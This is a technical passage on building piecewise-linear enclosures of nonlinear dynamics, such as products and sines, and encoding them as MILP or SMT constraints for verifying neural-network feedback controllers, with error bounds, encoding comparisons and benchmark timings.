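The sum and the difference are linear, so only two squares remain, each a function of one variable. Both x + y and x − y range over an interval of width W = Δx + Δy. With n equal segments per square, secants above and midpoint tangents below, each bound on a square is off by at most W²/(4n²). An upper bound on the product combines an upper bound on the first square with a lower bound on the second. Its error is at most

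¼ (W²/(4n²) + W²/(4n²)) = W²/(8n²)

On the wider box, W = 1.5. One segment per squared term bounds the error by 0.28, which is worse than McCormick's 0.125. Two segments give 0.070 and four give 0.018. The bound is inversely proportional to the square of the number of segments, so this method becomes more efficient than McCormick's inequalities as the tolerance tightens. If x and y have equal ranges, ten segments per squared term give the same error bound as McCormick's inequalities on 50 sub-boxes.

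The method's error is needlessly large when one factor varies much more than the other, because it depends on (Δx + Δy)² instead of ΔxΔy. Replacing x and y by rx and y/r, with r chosen to make the two ranges equally wide, leaves the product unchanged and reduces the error bound to ΔxΔy/(2n²).

Siefert and colleagues compared how many binary variables this squares-based method and a two-dimensional grid of similar accuracy need for x and y between −1 and 1. With three grid values per axis, the grid needed 5 and the squares-based method needed 10. With twelve, the grid needed 122 and the squares-based method needed 34. The number of grid cells grows quadratically with the number of values per axis, while the number of segments grows linearly.

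### Composing enclosures on a grid

OvertPoly does not keep the product as a separate constraint. It combines the enclosures of the factors into a single enclosure of v cos θ over a grid in θ and v. OVERT's breakpoints for the cosine give the grid values of θ, and the ends of the speed range give those of v. The algorithm extends both enclosures to this common grid and computes a lower and an upper value at every grid point. It then divides the grid into triangles and interpolates linearly on each one. (With more variables, the triangles become higher-dimensional simplices.)

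Sums are easy, because adding the two lower values and the two upper values at each grid point gives a valid enclosure. For a difference, the lower value is the first function's lower value minus the second's upper value. Products are harder because interpolation is linear and a product is not. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, and the grid consists of the four corners of the square. The factors x and y are linear, so their enclosures are exact, and multiplying them at the corners gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the diagonal that divides the square into triangles runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), interpolation gives ½ at the centre, where the true product is ¼. If it runs the other way, interpolation gives 0. The lower and upper values coincide at each corner, so the resulting enclosure is a single surface that misses the true product at the centre in both cases.

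Akinwande and colleagues avoid this by working with whole cells:

1. On each cell, take the lowest lower value and the highest upper value of each factor, so that a constant interval contains the factor throughout the cell.
2. Multiply the two intervals. The smallest and largest of the four endpoint products bound xy on the cell.
3. At each grid point, take the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound among all the cells that meet there.

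Step 3 makes the bounds at every corner of a cell at least as loose as the cell's own interval. The bounds interpolated between the corners are then at least as loose too, so they enclose the product throughout the cell. In the one-cell example, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1 everywhere.

Quotients work in the same way, but the theorem requires the divisor's whole enclosure to avoid zero. Checking only the grid points is not enough, since the enclosure could be positive at one point and negative at the next.

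Cell-by-cell composition is sound but loose. If both factors are positive and each cell is hₓ by h_y, the error can reach x₁h_y + y₁hₓ − hₓh_y. Halving both cell dimensions only roughly halves this error, whereas halving both ranges divides McCormick's error by four. The table compares the four methods on the wider box, treating the cosine as exact.

| Treatment of v cos θ, for v in [1, 2] and cos θ in [½, 1] | One-variable functions to bound | Error of the upper bound |
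|---|---|---|
| Logarithms, ξ = 0.01, two tangents each | 3 | up to 0.17, before bounding the exponential |
| McCormick, no splitting | 0 | up to 0.125 |
| Difference of squares, four segments each | 2 | at most 0.018 |
| Grid composition, 4 × 4 cells in v and cos θ | 0 | up to 0.47 |

### What the tighter product is worth

For functions of few variables, OvertPoly can use McCormick's inequalities in place of interval products. Akinwande and colleagues compared the two on the unicycle car over five steps. Interval arithmetic gave a reachable set with a volume of 2.22 × 10⁻⁶ in 19.8 seconds. McCormick's inequalities gave a volume of 9.76 × 10⁻⁷, which is 56 per cent smaller, in 23.8 seconds. The state has four dimensions, so an evenly spread reduction would shorten each side of the set by about 19 per cent.

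This is a modest gain considering how much tighter McCormick's inequalities are. One reason is that a box around the next position depends only on the smallest and largest values of v cos θ. A product over a box of speeds and cosines takes its extreme values at the corners, where McCormick's inequalities are exact, and interval arithmetic finds the same values. The two methods therefore give the same range of positions over one step from a box. McCormick's inequalities do better when a query covers several steps, because the speed and heading that determine one position also influence later ones.

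CLIPPER normally takes OvertPoly's composed enclosure of v cos θ and replaces it with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound over a box. Akinwande and colleagues later compared this with a version that bounds the cosine and the product separately and then combines the linear bounds. At step 15 of the car benchmark, the separate bounds gave a set 3.3 times smaller than the composed enclosure did (a volume of 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ compared with 4.07 × 10⁻⁶), but took seven times as long to compute (88.3 seconds compared with 12.4). Neither version subdivided the box, which would have tightened both.

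### How errors combine within an expression

Rewriting is sound however loose the individual bounds are, but a user deciding where to add segments needs to know how much each bound contributes to the total error. Glunt and colleagues derive a formula for this. Suppose f takes inputs g₁, …, gₖ, and approximations of these inputs have errors of at most ε₁, …, εₖ. Let f̄ be a piecewise-linear approximation of f with an error of at most τ, and let dᵢ be the steepest slope of f̄ in its i-th input, ignoring sign. Then the error of the whole approximation is at most

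ε = τ + d₁ε₁ + … + dₖεₖ

The proof splits the error into two parts. Moving from the approximate inputs to the exact ones changes f̄ by at most Σ dᵢεᵢ, and replacing f̄ with f at the exact inputs changes the value by at most τ.

Glunt and colleagues prove this for a single linear piece and extend it to several by repeating the argument on each. This leaves out the case where the exact and approximate inputs fall on different pieces. The formula still holds there if f̄ is continuous, but it can fail if f̄ jumps. For example, rounding to the nearest whole number approximates f(y) = y with an error of at most 0.5 and a slope of zero on each piece. If the exact input is 0.4 and the approximate one is 0.6, the result is 1 instead of 0.4. The error is 0.6, but the formula gives a bound of only 0.5.

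McCormick's bounds are continuous, so the formula applies to v cos θ. Take the upper bound on the product as f̄. Its error is at most ΔvΔw/4, where w = cos θ, and its slope in w is one of the two endpoints of the speed range. The speed is an exact input and contributes no error. If the cosine's bounds have an error of at most ε_w, and v₁ is the highest speed, the total for positive speeds is

ε = ΔvΔw/4 + v₁ε_w

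The lower bound gives the same result. By the M h²/8 law, a single segment bounds the cosine to within 0.0000065 over the car's initial set. The total error is 0.000022 + 1.51 × 0.0000065 ≈ 0.000031. The update multiplies this by 0.2, so the first step adds less than 0.00001 of error to the position.

On the wider box, the formula shows where more segments would help. A cosine bound with n equal segments over [0, π/3] has an error of at most 0.137/n², so

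ε = 0.125 + 0.274/n²

The total error is 0.399 with one cosine segment, 0.142 with four and 0.125 with forty. After the first few segments, almost all the error comes from the product, so refining the cosine further gains little. Keeping four segments and splitting the speed range in half reduces the total to about 0.080, with 0.0625 from the product and 0.0171 from the cosine.

The formula can overestimate the error because it adds the sizes of errors that might cancel. With the difference of squares, the error in the cosine enters both squares. Applying the formula to each one gives a contribution of 2.25ε_w, although an error of ε_w in the cosine can change the product by at most 2ε_w. The overestimate is much larger with the logarithmic method. The logarithm's steepest slope is 1/ξ, so for ξ = 0.01 the formula multiplies ε_w by more than 100. The formula combines the steepest slopes of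 the logarithm and the exponential, even though the logarithm is that steep only near ξ, where the exponential is almost flat.

For a chain of one-variable functions approximated by secants, Glunt and colleagues bound the error using the largest slope of each original function f instead of the slopes of its approximation f̄. This is safe because a secant has the same slope as the curve at some point between its endpoints, and it lets the user calculate the error bound before building any approximation. They test it on (sin(1/x))² for x between 1 and 3, with a tolerance of 0.01 for each of the three functions. The total error bound is 0.0427 with the original functions' slopes and 0.0391 with the approximations' slopes.

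Because the total error bound is a weighted sum of the tolerances, an optimiser can divide a fixed number of breakpoints among the parts of an expression. Glunt and colleagues did this for a function that sums the strengths of four signals, each fading with distance from its source. The function decomposes into 28 one-variable functions, 12 of which are nonlinear. The optimiser took 0.02 seconds to allocate 163 breakpoints with a guaranteed error of at most 0.445. The actual error was about 0.33, compared with about 0.60 for the same number of evenly spaced breakpoints.

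## Writing the bounds as MILP or SMT constraints

A MILP needs extra variables to select the segment that covers θ, because it has no constraint that does this directly. The number of binary variables among them and the strength of the *linear relaxation* both depend on the encoding. The relaxation is the linear program the solver starts from, in which the binary variables can take fractional values. The solver can discard a branch early only if the relaxation already rules it out.

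OVERT's upper bound U on the sine over [−π/2, π/2] makes a convenient example. It has two segments on each side of the inflection point and, with OVERT's outward shift of 0.01, joins five points:

(−1.571, −0.99), (−0.881, −0.761), (0, 0.01), (1, 1.01), (1.571, 1.01)

Let w stand for sin θ. The constraint to encode is w ≤ U(θ).

### A sum of hat functions

Sidrane and colleagues write each bound as a single formula. For each point (xᵢ, Uᵢ) they define a hat function Hᵢ, which equals 1 at xᵢ, falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring breakpoints and stays at 0 beyond them. The bound is then

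U(θ) = Σ Uᵢ Hᵢ(θ)

because the two sides agree at every breakpoint and are straight in between. A hat is the lower of two sloping lines, cut off at zero:

Hᵢ(θ) = max(0, min((θ − xᵢ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁), (xᵢ₊₁ − θ)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)))

The hat at 1, for example, is max(0, min(θ, 1.752(1.571 − θ))). The hats at the two ends have only one sloping side, so they do not need the min. (The preprint's formula for this bound has a sign error in the hat at 0, where x − 1 should be 1 − x. As printed, that hat vanishes between −0.881 and 1, and the bound loses its safety margin at 0.)

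Five hats contain five max operations and three min operations. Each operation needs one binary variable, so the four segments need eight binary variables, and m segments need 2m.

### One ReLU per breakpoint

A bound is also determined by its starting height, its first slope and the change of slope at each interior breakpoint. The function max(0, θ − xᵢ) is zero to the left of xᵢ and has slope 1 to the right, so a multiple of it can supply each change:

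U(θ) = −0.99 + 0.332(θ + 1.571) + 0.544 max(0, θ + 0.881) + 0.124 max(0, θ) − max(0, θ − 1)

This takes three ReLUs, or m − 1 for m segments. The formula is a small neural network with one hidden layer, so a ReLU verifier can accept it alongside the controller without modification.

In a MILP, each of these ReLUs gets the same four inequalities as a neuron of the controller. For r = max(0, θ + 0.881), the input lies between l = −0.690 and h = 2.451, which gives

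r ≥ 0, r ≥ θ + 0.881, r ≤ 2.451δ, r ≤ θ + 0.881 + 0.690(1 − δ)

Modellers call this a *big-M* encoding, after the habit of writing one large constant M in place of both h and −l. Any sufficiently large M is correct when δ is 0 or 1, but the choice matters in the relaxation. For an input z, the best fractional δ allows r to be as large as

h(z − l)/(h − l)

so the relaxation contains the whole triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (h, h). At θ = −0.881, where r should be 0, the tight bounds allow r to reach 0.54. Bounds of −10 and 10 would allow it to reach 5. Since r has the coefficient 0.544 in U, the looser bounds raise the limit on w by another 2.4, which is more than the entire range of the sine. The relaxation would then say nothing useful about w until the solver fixed δ.

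Good bounds can also remove binary variables. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is r = z, and if h ≤ 0, it is r = 0. Akinwande and colleagues tested this on the controller by replacing MaxSens, the method OVERT uses to bound each neuron's input, with CROWN, which adds a backward pass through the network. On TORA, a spring-mounted cart steadied by a rotating weight, CROWN reduced the number of neurons that needed a binary variable from 126 to 53 and cut the running time by 13 per cent. On the unicycle car, whose controller has only one hidden layer, it eliminated none of the five binary variables. The reachable sets kept the same volume in both cases, because tighter bounds speed up the search without changing the exact encoding's solutions.

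Even with exact values of l and h, the big-M relaxation can be loose when z is a weighted sum. Take y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Here z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the relaxation allows y up to (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 that is 0.5, but the true value is 0. Adding y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂ closes the gap. Anderson and colleagues derived such constraints for general neurons in 2020, but there is one for every subset of a neuron's inputs, so a solver can add only some of them.

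### Weights on the breakpoints

The *convex-combination* encoding gives each breakpoint a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to 1, and sets

θ = Σ λᵢxᵢ and U(θ) = Σ λᵢUᵢ

At most two weights may be nonzero, and they must belong to neighbouring breakpoints. This condition is a special ordered set of type 2 (SOS2) constraint. Without it, weights of 0.39 on the breakpoint at θ = −1.571 and 0.61 on the breakpoint at θ = 1 would give a height of 0.23 at θ = 0 instead of 0.01.

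Some MILP solvers accept an SOS2 condition directly and branch on it. Otherwise, one binary variable per segment can enforce it:

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ = 1

λ₀ ≤ b₁, λ₁ ≤ b₁ + b₂, λ₂ ≤ b₂ + b₃, λ₃ ≤ b₃ + b₄, λ₄ ≤ b₄

For example, if b₂ = 1, only λ₁ and λ₂ can be positive. The hybrid zonotopes of Siefert and colleagues store the same information in two matrices, one containing the breakpoints and the other showing which breakpoints belong to which segment. Their 20-segment approximation of the sine on [−4, 4] needs 20 two-valued variables and 42 continuous variables.

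Four segments need only two binary variables if each segment has a two-digit code. Suppose the codes, from left to right, are 00, 01, 11 and 10, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the digits. The constraints are

λ₀ + λ₁ ≤ 1 − δ₁, λ₃ + λ₄ ≤ δ₁

λ₀ + λ₄ ≤ 1 − δ₂, λ₂ ≤ δ₂

With δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 1, the weights λ₀, λ₃ and λ₄ must be zero, which leaves the second segment. In general, m segments need ⌈log₂ m⌉ binary variables.

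Neighbouring codes must differ in exactly one digit, as in a *Gray code*. Ordinary binary counting (00, 01, 10, 11) changes both digits at the middle breakpoint, so neither digit could restrict λ₂. The code 00 would then allow λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ to be positive together, and the encoding could skip the breakpoint at −0.881. Huchette and Vielma's *Nonconvex piecewise linear functions* (2017) describes the logarithmic encodings as *ideal*, meaning that the binary variables have whole-number values at every corner of the relaxation and no convex relaxation is tighter.

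The table compares the encodings when every min, max and ReLU has the tightest possible bounds. The last column gives the largest w that the relaxation allows at θ = 0, where the bound itself is 0.01.

| Encoding of four segments | Binary variables | Added continuous variables | Binary variables for m segments | Largest w at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat functions | 8 | 8 | 2m | 1.13 |
| Sum of ReLUs | 3 | 3 | m − 1 | 0.30 |
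| Convex combination | 4 | 5 | m | 0.23 |
| Logarithmic | 2 | 5 | ⌈log₂ m⌉ | 0.23 |

The hats do worst because the solver relaxes each one separately. At θ = 0 it can assign weights of 0.61 and 0.50 to the hats at 1 and 1.571 without reducing the hat at 0, although the true hats always add up to 1.

### Which breakpoints need a binary variable

The term −max(0, θ − 1) in the ReLU sum does not need a binary variable. It can be written as −r₃ with only the constraints r₃ ≥ 0 and r₃ ≥ θ − 1. These allow r₃ to exceed max(0, θ − 1), but a larger r₃ only lowers the upper bound on w, so no new value of w becomes feasible. The other two ReLUs have positive coefficients, so values that are too large would raise the bound. They still need binary variables, which leaves the sum with two instead of three. In general, an upper bound needs binary variables only where its slope increases, and a lower bound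 only where its slope decreases.

If the slope of an upper bound never increases, the bound is concave and needs no binary variables at all. It is then the lowest of its straight lines, and the constraint is a list of linear inequalities. On [0, π/2], the upper bound on the sine without the shift is just

w ≤ θ and w ≤ 1

A convex lower bound works in the same way. On a piece of constant curvature, OVERT's tangents always form the half of the enclosure that needs no binary variables, and each extra tangent adds one linear inequality. Its secants form the other half, which needs binary variables unless there is only one secant. The pendulum's enclosure over [1, 1.2] has a single secant, so it consists of two inequalities. OVERT's hat formula uses binary variables for both halves regardless.

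The lower and upper bounds can also share variables. OVERT's lower bound on the sine has breakpoints at −1, 0 and 0.881, so handling the bounds separately takes two logarithmic encodings with two binary variables each. Lyu, Hicks and Huchette (2023), in *Building Formulations for Piecewise Linear Relaxations of Nonlinear Functions*, merge the breakpoints and use one set of weights for both bounds. The sine then has six segments and needs three binary variables. In their experiments, merging made the solver up to six times faster.

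They save more by treating the region between the bounds as a union of convex polygons. The sine's enclosure splits into four polygons at −0.881, 0 and 0.881, so two binary variables are enough for both bounds together. No split is needed at −1 or 1, because the slope changes there keep the polygons convex. This version was up to four times as fast as the best merged encoding, although the test problems came from robot-arm positioning and product design, not from closed loops with neural networks.

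### Grids in several variables

OvertPoly's grid enclosures of functions such as v cos θ use weights in the same way, but the nonzero weights must all belong to the corners of one simplex. In n dimensions a simplex has n + 1 corners.

A grid cell can be divided into simplices by rescaling its coordinates to s₁, …, sₙ between 0 and 1 and assigning one simplex to each ordering of their values. In a square, s₁ ≥ s₂ gives one triangle and s₂ ≥ s₁ the other. There are n! orderings, and no division that uses only the cell's corners can produce more simplices, because each has at least 1/n! of the cell's volume. Some divisions produce fewer; for example, a cube can be cut into five tetrahedra instead of six.

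OvertPoly's basic encoding uses one binary variable per simplex and one weight per grid point. Its compact encoding gives each simplex a binary code and its own n + 1 weights. For each digit k, the weights of all simplices with a 1 in that position sum to at most δₖ, and the weights of all simplices with a 0 there sum to at most 1 − δₖ. The table shows the sizes of these encodings for four cells per axis and n! simplices per cell.

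| Variables | Cells | Simplices | Binary variables, compact encoding | Weights, compact encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 5 | 96 |
| 3 | 64 | 384 | 9 | 1,536 |
| 4 | 256 | 6,144 | 13 | 30,720 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 2,949,120 | 22 | 20,643,840 |

The logarithm keeps the number of binary variables small, but the number of continuous variables still grows too fast for functions of many variables.

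Akinwande and colleagues' printed formula for the compact encoding contains an error that would make proofs unsound. It uses the upper values U for both the upper and the lower limit on the output y. If p(S, j) is corner j of simplex S and λ(S, j) its weight, the correct constraints are

Σ λ(S, j) L(p(S, j)) ≤ y ≤ Σ λ(S, j) U(p(S, j))

where both sums run over all simplices and all their corners. With U on both sides, y would have to lie exactly on the upper surface. The MILP would exclude true transitions, and an UNSAT answer would prove nothing.

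Products can be enclosed without dividing rectangular cells into triangles, because the convex hull of the four corner points of xy over a cell is exactly the region that McCormick's inequalities describe. At the centre of the unit square, the hull contains every height from 0 to ½, including the true value of ¼ that both triangulations miss. Lyu and colleagues select a cell by applying one SOS2 condition to the column totals of the weights and another to the row totals. In n dimensions with four cells per axis, this takes 2n binary variables and 5ⁿ weights. Four dimensions therefore require 8 binary variables and 625 weights, compared with 13 and 30,720 for the simplices.

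### Measured effect of the encoding

Akinwande and colleagues timed OvertPoly with both of its encodings and, separately, with the first 100 of Anderson's extra ReLU constraints.

| Model | TORA | Unicycle |
|---|---|---|
| One binary variable per simplex | 519.6 s | 1,948.6 s |
| Logarithmic encoding | 354.4 s | 1,634.3 s |
| One binary variable per simplex, 100 extra ReLU constraints | 304.8 s | 2,285.5 s |

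The logarithmic encoding reduced solving time by 32 per cent on TORA and 16 per cent on the unicycle. (Akinwande and colleagues report these as speed increases of 46 and 19 per cent.) They infer from these modest gains that the number of binary variables is not the main influence on solving time. The experiment does not establish this, because giving each simplex its own weights also tightens the relaxation, and either change could account for the gain. TORA's dynamics have only one nonlinear term, a sine, while its controller has 300 hidden neurons, so the network plausibly accounts for most of the remaining solving time. The extra ReLU constraints reduced solving time on TORA but increased it on the unicycle, where processing them took more time than the tighter relaxation saved.

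Leaving out irrelevant constraints made a much larger difference. To compute a box around the next state, OvertPoly minimises and maximises each state variable. A *flat* model includes the constraints for every state variable in each of these problems. OvertPoly instead builds a dependency graph linking each variable to those its update uses, and drops the constraints for the others.

The adaptive cruise control benchmark has six state variables, which are the position, velocity and acceleration of a leading car and a following car. Each update involves only two or three of them. For example, each car's next position depends only on its current position and velocity. The controller's output enters only the equation for the following car's acceleration, so one-step bounds on the other five variables do not need the network. The flat model took 186.1 seconds and the graph-based model took 12.2.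 On the two-variable pendulum, where less can be left out, the times were 2.6 and 1.1 seconds.

Dropping these constraints does not loosen a one-step box, because every state in the domain has a successor that satisfies them. Dropping them saves less when a query covers several steps, because the following car's position after three steps depends on its velocity after two, its acceleration after one and hence the controller's first output. The leading car's motion never depends on the controller.

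### Passing the constraints to a ReLU solver

Reluplex and its successor Marabou need no binary variables. Their input is a set of linear constraints together with a list of variable pairs (z, r) that must satisfy r = max(0, z). For the bound on the sine, the user adds the pairs for z₁ = θ + 0.881 and z₂ = θ, the inequalities r₃ ≥ 0 and r₃ ≥ θ − 1, and

w ≤ −0.99 + 0.332(θ + 1.571) + 0.544r₁ + 0.124r₂ − r₃

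The solver treats these pairs exactly like the controller's neurons. It can also handle hat functions, because min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b), but encoding the four segments that way takes eight ReLUs.

Suppose the simplex method finds values that satisfy every linear constraint, with θ = 0.5, z₁ = 1.381 and r₁ = 2. These values violate the ReLU relation r₁ = max(0, z₁), so the solver changes r₁ to 1.381 or z₁ to 2, then adjusts other variables to restore any linear constraint that this breaks. If z₁ and r₁ keep violating the relation, the solver splits the problem into one case with z₁ ≤ 0 and r₁ = 0 and another with z₁ ≥ 0 and r₁ = z₁. In a MILP, δ = 0 and δ = 1 represent these two cases.

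Sidrane and colleagues report a speed-up from switching from Reluplex to a MILP but give no timings, so their result is weak evidence about newer ReLU solvers. The choice of MILP solver also matters. *OVERTVerify.jl*, the public implementation of OVERT's verification method from Stanford's SISL laboratory, uses the open-source solver GLPK by default, but SISL recommends the commercial solver Gurobi, which was used for the published experiments.

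### Adding constraints only where a candidate needs them

All these encodings fix the segments before the search begins, including segments over angles that no near-counterexample ever visits. *Incremental linearization* starts with almost no bounds and adds them during the search. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*, apply it to the sine and the exponential as follows:

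1. Replace sin θ with an unknown function that must satisfy only a few simple properties of the sine, and give the resulting linear problem to an SMT solver.
2. If the answer is UNSAT, stop. The original problem has no solution either.
3. If the answer is SAT, compare the solver's value for sin θ with upper and lower limits from a Taylor series.
4. If the value lies outside those limits, add linear constraints that exclude it, and solve again.

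The new constraints depend on the curvature. Suppose the solver proposes θ = 1 and w = 0.9. The sine is concave there and the candidate lies above it, so a tangent excludes the candidate:

w ≤ 0.8415 + 0.5403(θ − 1) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ π

If the solver proposes w = 0.7 instead, the candidate lies below the curve and no tangent can exclude it. The algorithm then draws secants from the new point to the nearest points that it used for earlier secants. If those are 0 and π, the constraints are

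w ≥ 0.8414θ for 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1

w ≥ 0.3929(π − θ) for 1 ≤ θ ≤ π

The SMT solver has to consider which of the two intervals contains θ, so secants add case distinctions, as they add binary variables in a MILP.

When every proposed value lies within its Taylor limits, the algorithm tries to prove that the original problem has a solution. It checks whether the formula holds for all function values within those limits, which must include the true values. If it does, the SAT answer is correct for the original problem, whereas a fixed enclosure requires a separate check to establish this. If it doesn't, the algorithm narrows the limits and continues. It may run out of time before finding an answer, since nobody knows in advance how many rounds a problem will take.

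Cimatti and colleagues built the method into the SMT solver MathSAT, which then decided more of their benchmarks than the nonlinear solvers iSAT3 and dReal or the theorem prover MetiTarski. Of these tools, MetiTarski's approach is the closest to a fixed enclosure. According to *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026), it relies on upper and lower bounds that the user supplies at the start, and it cannot prove that a solution exists. Work on the method continues, for example in *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2026).

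Sidrane and colleagues point out that the early splitting of ReLUs is again the obstacle for learned controllers. A solver that uses incremental linearization may need only a few tangents and secants for the pendulum's sine, but it would still have to handle the smaller controller's 50 neurons at every time step.

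## Choosing the number of segments

A fixed enclosure requires choosing the number of segments before the search begins. The choice depends on the width of the domain, how strongly the nonlinear term affects the state, and how much of the search the controller already accounts for.

### From a tolerance to a count

The M h²/8 law turns a tolerance into a segment count. If n equal segments cover a domain of width W, each has width W/n, so a bound made of secants has an error of at most ε when

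n ≥ W √(M/(8ε))

For the sine, M = 1 works on every domain. The table gives the resulting segment counts and the number of binary variables that one such bound needs under each encoding.

| Tolerance ε | Segments, width 1 | Segments, width 2 | Hat functions, width 1 | Sum of ReLUs, width 1 | Convex combination, width 1 | Logarithmic, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
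| 0.01 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 12 | 23 | 24 | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 36 | 71 | 72 | 35 | 36 | 6 |

Apart from rounding, doubling the interval's width doubles the number of segments, and a tolerance ten times smaller requires about 3.2 times as many. On the pendulum's initial set, which is 0.2 wide, one segment meets a tolerance of 0.01 and three meet 0.001. An enclosure over [−4, 4] would need 29 segments for a tolerance of 0.01 and 90 for 0.001.

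The formula can overestimate the number of segments needed where the curvature varies. Over [0, π/2], it gives 18 segments at a tolerance of 0.001, but about 14 are enough if the segments are longer near 0. OVERT's tangents need one more segment than the formula gives, because the two outermost tangents touch the curve at the ends of the domain.

With the logarithmic encoding, it makes sense to round the number of segments up to a power of two. Twelve and sixteen segments both need four binary variables, but sixteen halve the error to about 0.0005. The extra segments still add continuous variables, and how many depends on the enclosure. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) compares two ways of enclosing a function with N breakpoints, both of which need N − 1 binary variables. Thickening a single approximation by its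 largest error takes 2N + 2 continuous variables, while OVERT's separate upper and lower bounds take 4N − 4. For twelve segments (N = 13), that is 28 against 48. OVERT's enclosure is usually tighter, however, because the gap between its bounds narrows near the breakpoints.

OVERT's safety margin also limits how much extra segments can reduce the error. The published bounds for the pendulum's sine include this margin as an outward shift of 0.01, so their error cannot fall below 0.01 however many segments they have. Going from four segments to twelve on a domain of width 1 would reduce the guaranteed error only from 0.02 to 0.011. A user who wants a smaller error has to reduce the shift as well.

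### OVERT's two per cent rule

Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments in all their experiments to keep the largest relative error below 2 per cent. If relative error means the distance between the bound and the function divided by the function's magnitude, one secant is enough over the pendulum's initial set, and at least five are needed over [0, π/2]. The rule is strictest near θ = 0, where the sine is small, and no bound with a safety margin can satisfy it at θ = 0.

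The rule is easy to apply, but it ignores how much the update scales the term. The pendulum's update multiplies the sine by 0.2, so an error of 0.02 in the sine changes the angular velocity by at most 0.004 in one step. In TORA, the spring-mounted cart, the coefficient is 0.01, so the same error changes the state by at most 0.0002. The cruise control model has a friction term that multiplies the square of the speed by 0.00002. At a speed of 30, a 2 per cent error in the square is 18, but it changes the acceleration by less than 0.0004.

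It is better to start from the error that the user can accept in the state after one step. Dividing this error by the term's coefficient gives the tolerance for the term. For an error of 0.001, the tolerance is 0.005 for the pendulum's sine and 0.1 for TORA's, which require five and two segments respectively on a domain of width 1.

### Why the controller usually dominates

Sidrane and colleagues found that the solving time of their MILPs was much more sensitive to the binary variables of the network than to those of the dynamics. They had expected more segments to make the MILPs harder, because each segment adds binary variables. They report the finding as an observation, without timings for different segment counts.

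The number of variables is part of the explanation. The smaller pendulum controller contributes 1,250 ReLUs over 25 steps. A four-segment secant bound on the sine needs two binary variables per step in the logarithmic encoding, or 50 in total. If hat functions encode both bounds with four segments each, the total is 400, still less than a third of the controller's 1,250.

The ReLU variables can also create many more cases than the segment variables. Only one segment can be active at a time, so going from four segments to twelve only triples the number of cases per step, to twelve. ReLUs can be active in many combinations. Each of the 25 neurons in the controller's first layer switches along a straight line in the plane of angle and angular velocity, and 25 lines divide a plane into at most 326 regions. The second layer can divide each region into at most 326 parts, so the controller may have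 up to about 106,000 linear pieces.

A third reason is that the solver gains little by choosing a segment on a narrow domain. Before any branching, a tight encoding allows v, the variable that represents sin θ, to be as low as the single chord across the whole domain. On a domain of width 0.2, that chord is at most 0.005 below the curve, so choosing a segment can change the next angular velocity by at most 0.001. The solver can therefore often discard a branch without choosing any segments.

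The TORA benchmarks support this account, since they keep the plant and the number of steps fixed while the controller changes. Sidrane and colleagues computed the reachable sets in 232 seconds with 75 hidden neurons and in a little over 18 hours with 300, about 280 times as long. When they checked only whether an unsafe state was reachable, the time increased much less, from 79 seconds to just under nine minutes.

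Even the number of neurons is a poor predictor of verification time. Akinwande and colleagues trained a new TORA controller with 300 hidden neurons, the same number as the original, and OvertPoly's time fell from 562 seconds to 2 seconds. Doubling the number of neurons raised it only to 3 seconds. A network's weights determine how many neurons can switch within the reachable set and how tightly the solver can bound them, and neither can be determined from the architecture alone.

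The modest gains from OvertPoly's logarithmic encoding suggest that the same holds for the plant's variables. But a better formulation can save much more time with the same pieces. *Tightening the mixed integer linear formulation for the piecewise linear approximation* (2025) reports that tighter constraints cut the best solving times by a factor of 4 to 23, except in one power-plant problem. One tightening, which put the linear pieces in a fixed order, shrank the feasible region but slowed the solver, possibly because it made each linear program larger without restricting the binary variables.

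There seems to be no published closed-loop experiment that varies the number of segments while holding the plant, controller and horizon fixed. The nearest substitute is a network routing study, *A column generation-based fixed-point heuristic for the service-aware multi-commodity flow problem* (2026), which compares 5, 10 and 20 evenly spaced breakpoints with breakpoints chosen to meet a limit on the sum of squared errors. Solving times rose with the number of breakpoints. The loosest error limit was fastest and produced solutions for 61 instances. Twenty evenly spaced breakpoints gave the best objective value, 0.02 per cent above the baseline, but produced solutions for only 52 instances within the time limit. The routing problem has no neural network to dominate the search, so the study shows that adding segments can slow the solver, but not how much it would do so in a closed loop.

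### When the plant dominates

The plant can need more binary variables than the controller when the controller is small and the domain is wide. Siefert and colleagues built a single enclosure of a pendulum for angles from −4 to 4 and angular velocities from −8 to 8, and used it at every time step. The plant needed 45 binary variables, while the controller, with two layers of ten neurons, needed 20. OVERT avoids such wide domains by building an enclosure for each time step, although this advantage shrinks if the reachable sets grow.

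A large controller can also contribute few binary variables. In OvertPoly's test, only five of the 500 hidden neurons in the unicycle car's controller needed a binary variable. The sine, cosine and products in the car's dynamics can easily need more.

Refining a grid in several variables takes even more computation. Reducing the error to a quarter takes twice as many segments in a one-variable bound, but four times as many cells along each axis in OvertPoly's interval products. A 4 × 4 grid with 32 triangles becomes a 16 × 16 grid with 512. In three variables, the number of simplices rises from 384 to 24,576.

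Products that link many state variables have a similar effect. Akinwande and colleagues tested an aircraft model with six states, three for orientation and three for angular velocity, whose equations multiply these states together. OVERT's verification tool exceeded a three-hour limit on a query covering three steps, while OvertPoly stayed under the limit at 20 steps. Both tools encode the network in the same way, so the difference in speed must come mainly from how they handle the plant and which constraints they include. However, OvertPoly's reachable sets were several orders of magnitude larger at 20 steps.

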